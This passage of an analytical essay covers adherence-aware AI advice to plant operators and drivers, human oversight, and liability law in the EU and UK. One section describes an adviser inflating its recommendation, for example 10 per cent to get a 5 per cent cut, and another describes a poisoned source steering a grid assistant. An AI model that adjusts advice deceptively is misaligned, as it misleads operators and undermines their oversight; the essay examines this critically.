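Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, however close to 1, and for any chosen amount, there is a system in which advice designed for full adherence does worse than habit by that amount. The proof uses the same five states but moves the discount factor towards 1. As it does, the value of ending up in production rather than shutdown keeps growing, while the new procedure still adds at most 0.1.

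An operator who follows the advice 90 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of a shutdown, because she can follow one recommendation and ignore the other, in either order. With a discount factor of 0.99, her habit earns about 98.0, following the advice every time earns 98.1, and following it nine times out of ten earns 80.5. With a factor of 0.999, partial adherence earns about 180 units less than her habit.

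The loss is unlimited in absolute terms, but the total at stake also grows, and in this example the operator never loses more than half of what her habit would have earned. That is still far too much to risk for a possible gain of 0.1.

A small change to the example makes partial adherence helpful. Suppose State 5 is a mode of operation that earns 2 per step rather than a shutdown. An operator who follows half the advice now earns 0.775, more than the 0.50 she would earn from habit alone or the 0.55 from following all of the advice. This is complementarity, but it arises only because the flaws in the two policies happen to offset each other. A planner who knew the value of State 5 would go there through the new procedure and earn 1.05. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that mixing two policies can't beat both if one of them is the best available, so in their model partial adherence improves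 on the advice only when the advice is flawed.

### Fitting the advice to the person

The remedy is to include the person's likely response in the calculation. For each state, the algorithm picks the recommendation with the highest value of

*θ* × (value if she follows it) + (1 − *θ*) × (value if she follows her habit)

where each value includes the rewards from later steps, calculated in the same way. This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with adjusted rewards and probabilities, which standard methods can solve quickly.

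If the model is right, advice designed this way can't do worse than habit on average, because the algorithm can always recommend the habit itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that a designer who knows only a range for the adherence rate *θ*, and wants the best guaranteed result, should use the bottom of the range. Their method gives the same best advice even if the person refuses at the worst possible moments, as long as her probability of following it never falls below *θ*.

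One test of the idea used a simulated machine-replacement problem, in which a machine wears out through eight conditions and someone must decide when to repair it. If the person's habit is never to repair, advice designed for full adherence remains the best as long as she follows it at least 88 per cent of the time. Below that level, it can yield up to 13.3 per cent less than advice fitted to how often she follows it. If her habit is instead to repair the machine once it has broken, the loss is at most about 4 per cent. Fitting the advice therefore matters most for people who have poor habits and often fall back on them.

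Advice doesn't always need to be adjusted for the chance that the operator will refuse it. If each case stands alone and a refusal always means the same habitual action, the best decision is also the best advice, because a refusal can't spoil a later step. The same is true if the operator decides once, at the start, whether to follow the whole plan. At 50 per cent adherence, the plant in the five-state example then earns an average of 0.525 instead of 0.275. Designers could therefore ask operators to accept or reject a complete procedure before it begins. This might suit a plant start-up, but a driver in traffic can hardly commit to the next ten decisions in advance.

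### Estimating adherence

All this requires an estimate of *θ*. People often override advice (merchants in one field experiment rejected 71 per cent of a tool's recommendations), but the rate varies too much between people and tasks for a designer to guess it.

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate how likely an operator is to follow advice by counting how often she has followed it before. If she has followed 12 of 20 recommendations, the estimate is 0.60, and if she follows the next one, it rises to 13/21, or 0.62. Their algorithm starts without a model of the system and updates this estimate as it learns which actions work. They prove that it eventually finds the best recommendations, and they demonstrate it on a stock-control problem.

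The proof assumes that the person's adherence stays constant, that she always has the same habitual response to the same state, and that the algorithm has access to her habitual responses. Even under these assumptions, counting how often her actions match the advice can overestimate her adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that when the advice matches her habit, nobody can tell whether she followed it. Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations match what an operator would have done anyway, and she follows 10 of the other 40. A simple count gives 70 per cent adherence, but she follows only 25 per cent of the advice that differs from her habit. Overestimating adherence is dangerous because it leads to plans that fail when she follows only part of them.

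Adherence also depends on the situation. A driver may accept a new route on an empty road but refuse it in heavy rain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, therefore estimate a separate adherence rate for each combination of state and recommendation. They also let the AI withhold advice. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, so the AI gives advice only if advising well from then on would beat leaving the person alone by at least that amount. As a result, it gives little advice to people who already perform well or who never follow advice.

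One of their learning methods starts by assuming that the person will follow every recommendation, then lowers its estimate of adherence as the person refuses some. This is efficient, but the earliest recommendations assume too much adherence. In a plant, it would be safer to start with a low estimate and raise it. The method's worst-case guarantee also allows on the order of a million poor runs, ignoring constant factors, for a problem with 10 steps, 5 states, 4 actions and a target accuracy of 1 per cent of the maximum reward. Learning should be much faster in practice, but an operator would still want most of it to happen in a simulator.

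Traffic managers can estimate adherence across many drivers instead of one. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) describes a system that learns how drivers respond to different recommendations and chooses those that should bring actual traffic close to the ideal pattern. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 cars should ideally take a side road, and that 60 per cent of drivers advised to take it do so while everyone else stays on the main road. The system should then send the advice to 500 drivers. But if adherence rises to 90 per cent, perhaps because an accident has made the main road look bad, 450 cars will take the side road instead of 300.

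*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a November 2026 survey, describes this as a general problem. Human behaviour changes with context, so assumptions that held during design or testing may fail in operation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered modelling how the advice itself changes people's trust, but suspect the calculation would be intractable for long sequences of decisions.

### An operator with a hidden state

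Dave and colleagues replace the single adherence rate with a more general description of the person. The operator has an internal state that the AI can't observe, which might represent her confidence, her openness to advice or her reading of the situation. Her action depends on this state and on the AI's recommendation. The state then changes, partly at random and partly in response to the recommendation and the next measurement from the system.

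The AI therefore has to estimate both the condition of the machine and the condition of the person. It might estimate an 80 per cent chance that the machine is sound and a 30 per cent chance that the operator is tired. The framework's first theorem shows that the AI can track the two sets of probabilities separately and still find the best recommendation. With 1,000 possible machine states and 100 possible states of the person, it tracks 1,100 probabilities instead of 100,000.

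The AI scores each possible recommendation by adding the reward it expects now to the discounted value of the beliefs it expects to hold next. The published equations select the option with the minimum value, but the aim is to maximise reward, so "min" must be a slip for "max".

A second slip is in the rule for updating the AI's belief about the person. As printed, the rule uses the AI's recommendation and the next measurement but omits what the person just did. If an operator ignores a recommended repair, the AI should become more confident that he is tired or unwilling. Adding his last action to the rule corrects it, and the two beliefs can still be kept separate.

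No engineer has an exact model of a person, so Dave and colleagues allow an approximate one. This model must include a summary of the person that the AI can update at every step, and a prediction of how likely the person is to take each action. A designer can choose what the summary contains, such as how often the person has followed recent advice, or train a neural network to produce the summary from records of past behaviour.

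### The lazy operator

Dave and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated machine that can have zero, one or two failures. The operator can produce, inspect, or make a small or major repair. Neither the operator nor the AI can see the failures, so both judge the machine from the quality of its output.

The operator is either motivated or unmotivated. When motivated, he follows 97 per cent of recommendations to produce, inspect or make a major repair, but he never makes small repairs; he keeps producing instead. After a recommended major repair, he is unmotivated for one step and almost always produces, whatever the AI recommends.

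The AI learned to predict him from 10,000 simulated runs. It summarized him by the latest reading of output quality and whether he had followed the last two recommendations. Dave and colleagues then compared three arrangements over 100 simulations each.

| Arrangement | Reward over 10 steps | Reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's choices carried out with no person involved | 14.01 | 26.49 |
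| Advice fitted to the operator | 8.22 | 14.47 |
| Advice that ignores how he behaves | 2.76 | 0.73 |

Over 10 steps, fitting the advice to the operator recovered about half of the loss caused by the operator's behaviour. The unfitted adviser earned even less over 20 steps than over 10, probably because it kept recommending small repairs that never happened while the machine deteriorated.

Fitting the advice to the operator didn't always help. Under a different reward function that discouraged repairs, the unfitted advice earned 20.07 over ten steps and the fitted advice earned 19.91. Dave and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned model. When the operator's quirks hardly affect the best plan, modelling them adds a source of error and has little benefit.

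The simulation is good evidence that an adviser should allow for how people behave, but it is a weak argument for giving the operator the final say, because the best result came from removing him. He had no knowledge or skill that the AI lacked, so departing from good advice could only do harm.

### How accurate the model has to be

The second theorem in the framework limits the damage from an imperfect model of the person. Let *ε* be the largest error in the predicted probabilities, measured as half the sum of the differences. If an operator's true probabilities for four actions are 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, and the model predicts 92, 3, 3 and 2 per cent, the error is 0.05. The reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

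4*ε* × [*r* + (*γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*ᵀ) × (*V* + *r*)]

where *r* is the largest reward in a step, *γ* is the discount factor, *T* is the number of steps and *V* is the largest total the AI expects from any point onwards.

In the machine example, *γ* is 0.95 and the powers of *γ* over ten steps add up to 7.62. The largest reward is 2. The paper prints a reward of 3.0 for a major repair of a sound machine, but this is almost certainly a misprint for −3.0, since otherwise an operator who always made major repairs would earn more than the supposed ideal. With *ε* = 0.05, the bound is about 16 if *V* is 8.22 and about 25 if *V* is 14.01.

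A guarantee that the advice falls no more than 16 units short is nearly useless when the whole run earned 8.22. To guarantee a shortfall of less than 1 unit, the model would have to predict the operator's behaviour to within about 0.003. The theorem shows that the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to the model's error, and actual losses can be far smaller. But a model of a person is unlikely to be accurate enough for the theorem to be used to certify an adviser for a real plant.

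### What people do instead

Someone who rejects a recommendation may still depart from their usual habit. An operator told to cut the feed by 5 per cent, for example, may cut it by 3. Medical evidence also suggests that a model in which people either accept advice or revert to habit is too simple. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how advice affects the choice of neighbouring treatments as well as the ones the AI mentions. In one condition, the AI told participants which treatments to avoid. When it wrongly told them to avoid good plans, the share who chose those plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent, and neighbouring plans were then more likely to be optimal than the remaining options. The harm from bad advice therefore depends on what people choose instead.

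*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) treats the person's action as a random response to the recommendation, with probabilities that the adviser doesn't know. Its method uses records of past responses to estimate the expected loss of each recommendation, which is the average loss over everything people might do after hearing it. In the paper's example, a car follows another at 23 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres. The adviser can recommend one of five accelerations, and a formula gives each action a loss that combines speed, comfort and distance. In the hardest case, drivers do exactly what the adviser recommends only 45 per cent of the time. The expected losses below follow from the response probabilities in the paper.

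| Recommendation | Loss if the driver does it | Expected loss at 45% adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Hold speed | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Gentle acceleration is the best action, but "hold speed" is the best advice. In this model, most drivers who reject advice to accelerate gently brake firmly, which is the worst of the five actions. Most who reject "hold speed" accelerate, which does little harm. So when advice affects what people do if they reject it, the best advice can differ from the best action, even in a single, self-contained decision.

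At 80 per cent adherence, gentle acceleration becomes the best advice again, by a margin of only 0.003. Ma and colleagues derive a test that rules out recommendations using only the losses and a minimum adherence rate. At 90 per cent, it rules out everything except gentle acceleration, so the adviser doesn't need any data about how drivers respond. At the lower rates they tested, more than one recommendation remains, and the adviser needs records of what drivers did to learn which is best.

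Such records are sensitive because they show how individual people drive. Ma and colleagues add random noise to every recorded action before the adviser sees it. They measure privacy by how much changing one record could alter the probability of what the adviser receives. With the least noise they tried, that probability could change by a factor of up to about six million, which is hardly any protection. With the most noise, the limit falls to about 1.6, but the advice is clearly worse. A middle setting gives a limit of about six and does much less damage to the advice.

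This study uses synthetic drivers and 3.2 million synthetic records for each recommendation. The traffic situation never changes, and the loss covers only one second of driving. The study therefore shows that the method can find good advice despite the noise when drivers respond in a fixed pattern. The method assumes that real drivers respond as consistently, but the study does not test this.

### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

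Dave and colleagues assume that the person and the AI receive the same observations, so the person never has more information than the AI. They think this holds in most applications because an AI can take in so much data. But a plant operator may hear a bearing grinding when no sensor records the sound. The assumption excludes such "broken-leg" cases, where the person knows something important that the AI doesn't, and these cases are the best reason for giving a person the final say.

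It also supports the theorem about separate beliefs. If the operator knows nothing extra, her refusal tells the AI about her and nothing about the machine. If she can hear the bearing, her refusal is evidence of a fault. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault and recommends carrying on. The operator refuses 90 per cent of the time when there is a fault and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. After a refusal, the chance of a fault is

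(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67

An AI that follows the framework would leave its estimate at 10 per cent and conclude only that the operator is uncooperative. To use her knowledge, it would need to track the machine and the operator together, and it would lose the simplification that made the calculation manageable.

An adviser fitted to how a person responds can cancel out her good judgment. For example, an operator might make only half of every recommended cut to the feed because she knows that the thermometer reads too high. The AI calculates from the thermometer that the reactor needs a 5 per cent cut, but it recommends 10 per cent because it has learned that she halves its recommendations. She then cuts the feed by 5 per cent. A simpler adviser would have recommended 5 per cent, and she would have made the correct cut of 2.5 per cent.

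Grand-Clément and Pauphilet are more open about this limit. They list better information among the reasons people depart from advice, as when warehouse workers fold an item to fit a smaller box than the algorithm chose. But their formula treats informed and careless refusals the same, and they leave richer models to future work. Both frameworks are therefore most convincing where the AI has all the relevant information and people depart from its advice out of habit, haste or fatigue. In those settings, the person's judgment doesn't improve the result, so the case for leaving the decision with them has to rest on accountability.

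### Is it still honest advice?

An AI that recommends a 10 per cent cut to get a 5 per cent cut is misleading the operator about its calculation. She takes the number as the AI's view of what the reactor needs, but the AI chose it by predicting how she would respond.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies a similar temptation. It models an adviser who can predict what the client's AI assistant will recommend and knows that the client may combine the two recommendations. Suppose the right answer is 10, and the adviser expects the assistant to suggest 6 and the client to take the average. The adviser can then lead the client to 10 by recommending 14, even though nobody believes 14 is correct.

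Advice that agrees with an operator can also mislead her. In the plant start-up example, the best advice for an operator with less than 90 per cent adherence is to keep to her habit. She may take this as independent confirmation that the usual procedure is best, when the algorithm has calculated that she can't be relied on to complete a better one. Silence, which Chen and colleagues allow, at least avoids a false endorsement, but an operator may also read it as a sign that all is well. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes a system that advises building workers to rest or drink water. When it detects a significant drop in a worker's health, it issues the recommendation only with a chosen probability. If that probability were 80 per cent, one in five workers who needed a break would get no advice at that moment.

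The defence of such advice is that good advisers always consider who is listening. A driving instructor gives a nervous learner an easier route than the fastest one, and nobody calls that a lie. Faros and colleagues assume that the algorithm's objective matches the person's, so steering her serves her own goal. The defence is weaker in traffic, where a system that minimises total delay may send some drivers on slower routes to benefit others. Being open about this may not reduce adherence, though. *ReACT-TTC* (2026), a paper on sharing resources such as charging points, cites a study in which drivers followed recommendations framed around collective efficiency and ignored those that stressed their personal gain.

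A reasonable test is whether the advice would still work if the person knew how the AI had chosen it. "Make the major repair, because small repairs here tend to get skipped" passes. The operator may not like it, but he can follow it or choose the small repair instead. Recommending 10 per cent in order to get 5 fails, because an operator who found out would no longer know what the AI meant by any number. She might start dividing every recommendation by four, and the AI would then have to adjust to that.

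Designers could avoid most of the problem by displaying both the action the AI considers best and the plan it suggests if the operator is unlikely to carry that action through. An operator who knows about a broken sensor could then see what the AI calculated and correct it. However, some operators would choose the better action, fail to follow through, and end up in the situation the adjusted advice was meant to prevent. Existing simulations can't show how often that would happen, because simulated operators never find out that the AI has been adjusting its advice to them.

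## The objection that people carry responsibility without control

When an operator's judgment adds nothing to the AI's, the argument for leaving the decision with her is that someone has to be accountable for the result. Critics reply that this often means blaming her for results she couldn't control. She may have the right to overrule the AI but lack the time to do it, the information to do it well, or the standing to stop a process that her managers want to keep running. This breaks the rule that responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability, because her authority matches her responsibility on paper but her ability falls short of both.

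### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who bears responsibility for an accident in an automated system that she could only partly control. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and emergency pumps started. But a relief valve had jammed open, so cooling water was draining away, and the emergency water was blocked by other valves that someone had left shut after a test two days earlier.

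The operators didn't know about the valves. Alarms were going off, and they had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found deep problems in how the plant was run, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects that this story left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running, though she doesn't deny that the operators made things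 worse.

Three Mile Island is an awkward example for critics, because the automatic pumps were working until people overrode them. Someone who favours machine authority could cite it as a reason to lock the pumps on. Whether the operators were in control depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The operators could act, but they couldn't sense the state of the core, so they had no reliable way to achieve their goal of cooling it.

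Operators don't always get the blame. Elish contrasts the plant with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, and the manufacturer got the blame. She suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and when the operator could see that something was wrong. Her study deals with public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and a handful of accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

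Elish suggests re-examining how regulators certify automation. On her account, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, but no certificate covers whether pilots can take over in that time. If a handover then fails, the autopilot has met its specification, so the failure counts as the pilot's. Certification would therefore have to include the interaction between pilot and autopilot. She does not specify a test, but one candidate is a trial with ordinary crews, of the kind MCAS needed.

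### Rules that make a system look supervised

Elish is mostly concerned with what happens after an accident. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks the damage starts earlier, when a promise of human oversight helps a faulty system get adopted. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on how officials should supervise government algorithms, so its evidence comes from public administration, not control rooms.

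He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, whereas research suggests they mostly can't. Requiring oversight therefore reassures the public and makes an algorithm easier to adopt without removing its faults. When the algorithm then does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the frontline official who had the power to correct it.

The same thing could happen in a chemical plant. Suppose the managers can't show that an AI is safe enough to set the reactor's feed by itself, so they install it as an adviser, with an operator who must approve each change. If she approves nearly everything, the AI is effectively setting the feed, and the managers never had to show that it could do so safely. The objection also applies to regulators' levels of AI, under which the requirements for a system are generally less strict when a person makes the decision.

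Workload is often the reason people approve so much. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are frequently "on a tight schedule". Suppose an operator receives 40 recommendations an hour and needs four minutes to check each one properly. She can check 15 and has to decide the other 25 at a glance. Checking all 40 would take 160 minutes of work every hour, so the plant would need three operators. If it employs one and holds her responsible for all 40, she is answerable for 25 decisions an hour that she had no time to check properly.

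Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The demand for evidence also makes sense for control systems. A plant could put deliberate errors into an adviser's recommendations in a simulator and count how many its operators catch. Public approval of each system suits welfare offices better than chemical plants, where a safety regulator would be a more natural judge. Keeping a system out until someone has shown that people can supervise it can also do harm. Automatic brakes prevent many crashes that drivers don't, and it would make little sense to delay them because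 drivers supervise them badly. The evidence for such a system should show how well it works without supervision.

### Nominal and effective authority

In *SoK*, a review published in August, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, make a similar argument about power, water, transport and other critical infrastructure. They conclude that nominal authority may not give people effective control during an incident. An operator has nominal authority if the rules allow her to override the AI, but that authority is effective only if she can use it in time to change the outcome.

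They illustrate the gap with an imagined attack on an electricity grid. The grid company uses an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, fault reports and notices from suppliers. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is dangerous but looks plausible. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow the usual procedure. She could refuse, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to. Other software reuses the same false information, which makes the problem harder to contain.

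Thapa and colleagues also want engineers to measure how long it takes to contain a failure, from the moment it starts. Research on AI security often measures only how accurately or quickly software detects a problem, but someone then has to confirm the alert, interpret it, get permission and act. For authority to be effective,

time to notice + time to understand + time to get permission + time to act < time available

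Suppose these steps take an operator 20, 60, 90 and 10 seconds, or three minutes in total. If the damage becomes irreversible after two minutes, she has only nominal authority. Even an instant alert would leave her 40 seconds too late, but letting her act without a supervisor's permission would cut the total to 90 seconds. In this example, the company took away her control by requiring permission, and it could restore that control without changing the AI.

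Thapa and colleagues give several reasons why the gap may widen. Operators may rely too heavily on AI output, and newer systems are more persuasive and harder to interpret. An AI may pursue its objective in a way its owners never intended, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Software that acts by itself can also finish before anyone reviews its actions. Their review is based on published literature, not on observations in control rooms, so it explains how authority could become nominal but doesn't show how often this happens.

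Their remedy is "bounded deployment", limiting what the AI can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. A grid company might let the AI read data but not change settings, keep its advisory functions separate from the equipment that operates switches, and make every change reversible. A person would have to approve any action with serious consequences.

That last safeguard brings back the original problem, because requiring an operator's approval is no safer than having the operator oversee the AI if the operator approves everything. The other limits are more convincing, because approving a bad recommendation does less harm if the AI can alter only one substation at a time and the control system can undo the change automatically. But these limits would also prevent the AI from making large, rapid changes that might sometimes save the grid.

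### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals directly with whether overseers are able to oversee. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
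- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The organisation that uses the system also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

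Together, the two articles come close to requiring effective authority, but they are weaker on time and workload. "Necessary support" could include enough staff, but neither article limits the number of decisions per hour or sets a minimum time for each. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since an operator may know about it and still lack the four minutes she needs to check. Companies may also comply only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly.

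These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for AI in critical infrastructure, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity
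- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and pressure equipment

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to get technical standards and guidance first.

Even then, Article 14 will cover fewer control systems than its wording suggests. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article won't directly bind AI in cars, trains, marine equipment, drones or machinery. Oversight duties for those products have to come from each industry's own rules. Article 26 imposes no duties on a driver using a satnav for a private journey, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A tool that helps power grid operators prevent dangerous overloads is a much clearer case for coverage, provided it counts as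 a safety component.

Neither article determines who pays or faces prosecution after an accident. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers compensation and treats software as a product. It will let people harmed by defective software claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but it doesn't protect an operator from dismissal or from prosecution under national law.

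### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits in a self-driving car and could take control but isn't driving. While the car is driving itself, this person can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for things like insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

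Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must ensure that the car drives safely and legally, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. If someone is injured, an earlier law from 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

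Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to step in immediately. This rules out the job that critics object to most, in which a person watches a machine for hours and takes the blame for a moment's inattention. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

The car may still need the user to take over, but it must first issue a "transition demand" that she can perceive and give her enough time to prepare. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, whether or not she has taken control. The car must also be able to cope safely if she doesn't respond, as the HAVEit vehicles did by stopping themselves. How well this protects her will depend on how much notice regulators require. Ten seconds might be plenty for someone looking out of the window but far too little for someone absorbed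 in a film.

The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but its main provisions are not yet in operation. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, so no one in the driving seat in Britain can claim the immunity yet. In June 2025 the government brought forward one part, a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus-like services without a driver, to spring 2026. The Department for Transport sought evidence on the safety principles that same month and on the wider regulations in December 2025.

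The Act also distinguishes sharply between self-driving cars and cars that need supervision. Someone who must supervise a car while it steers and brakes is still its driver in law and is responsible for everything it does. Drivers could easily mistake such a car for a self-driving one, so the Act restricts marketing that might confuse them.

### Tempe and Key Largo

Two American cases show how courts treat supervised automation when no such law applies. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until just before the impact.

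The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but didn't classify her correctly or predict her path. According to Elish, Uber had disabled software that might have braked automatically, and the Volvo's factory-fitted safety features were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

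In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. In March that year, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

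Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and didn't. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly. Research on vigilance had shown this since the 1940s, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned about the same problem in automation in 1983. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each test car. The company controlled far more of the conditions that led to the crash than Vasquez did, yet only she was convicted of a crime.

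The other crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system he was supposed to supervise, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

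McGee settled with the victims. In their case against Tesla, they argued before a federal jury in Miami that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla was liable for about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

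Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so any further challenge would go to the federal appeals court.

Both drivers had looked away from the road because of a phone, and both companies had built systems that relied on drivers watching the road. The outcomes differ partly because civil juries can divide fault, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty. The Florida verdict better matches how control was divided, but it is one jury's view of one crash. It also came six years too late to affect that car's design.

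### Making responsibility follow control

Defenders of human authority can accept most of this criticism and still keep a person in charge. They argue that the critics have found badly designed jobs, and that organisations can design better ones. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as a combination of understanding the system, being able to intervene and being able to trace who was responsible. A person who can show that she did what could reasonably be expected at the critical moment then has a defence, and investigators have to look elsewhere. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the concept has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write into law.

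An organisation would have to settle training, staffing, interfaces and liability together. If the operator who gets 40 recommendations an hour has no time to look for the AI's mistakes, training her to spot them achieves little. Hiring two more operators gives her time, but they will all approve the same bad advice if their only information comes from the AI's faulty sensor. An independent gauge would fix that. And if she alone remains liable, her managers have less reason to pay for the staff or the gauge.

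Suppose two extra operators would cost £150,000 a year and prevent accidents with an expected cost of £400,000. A company that bears the whole cost of accidents will hire them. If it bears only a quarter, because operators take the blame and victims or insurers absorb the rest, hiring saves it £100,000 and costs £150,000, so it won't hire them. Liability should therefore fall mainly on whoever chooses the staffing and the equipment.

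The operator should still carry some responsibility. If she carries none, she has less reason to check, as Athey, Bryan and Gans's argument about effort suggests. It would be fair to hold her responsible for ignoring a clear warning that she had time to act on, and the company responsible for warnings that came too late or made no sense.

The EU and UK laws each do part of this:

| What has to be settled | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
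|---|---|---|
| Training | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training | The user must be fit and licensed to drive |
| Staffing and time | "Necessary support", with no minimum | Enough notice before a handover |
| Interface | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | A handover demand the user can perceive, and a car that copes if she ignores it |
| Liability | Not addressed | Responsibility for driving offences moves to the company while the car drives itself |

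The British Act comes closest to setting all four together, by taking the decision away from the person for as long as she isn't responsible for it. It has nothing comparable for someone who receives advice and still makes the decision. The EU's rules cover advisers, and from December 2027 they should give a grid operator in Europe better training, a clearer display and a way to stop the system. But neither article limits what she can be blamed for if she approves a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. American product liability law can move some of the cost to the manufacturer, as it did in Florida, but only after someone has been hurt and a jury has agreed.

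## Does the pair do better than its better member?

Liability rules settle who answers for a bad decision, but people running a plant also need to know which arrangement leads to the fewest bad decisions. Those who want the operator to have the final say usually expect her to catch some of the AI's mistakes, so that the two together do better than the AI alone. Those who favour machine authority expect that once the AI is better than the operator, she will reject more good advice than bad. Well over a hundred experiments have compared people, AI systems and pairs of the two on the same tasks, though few of those tasks resemble running a plant or a vehicle.

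### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 effects to analyse. To put different tests on one scale, the paper divides each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

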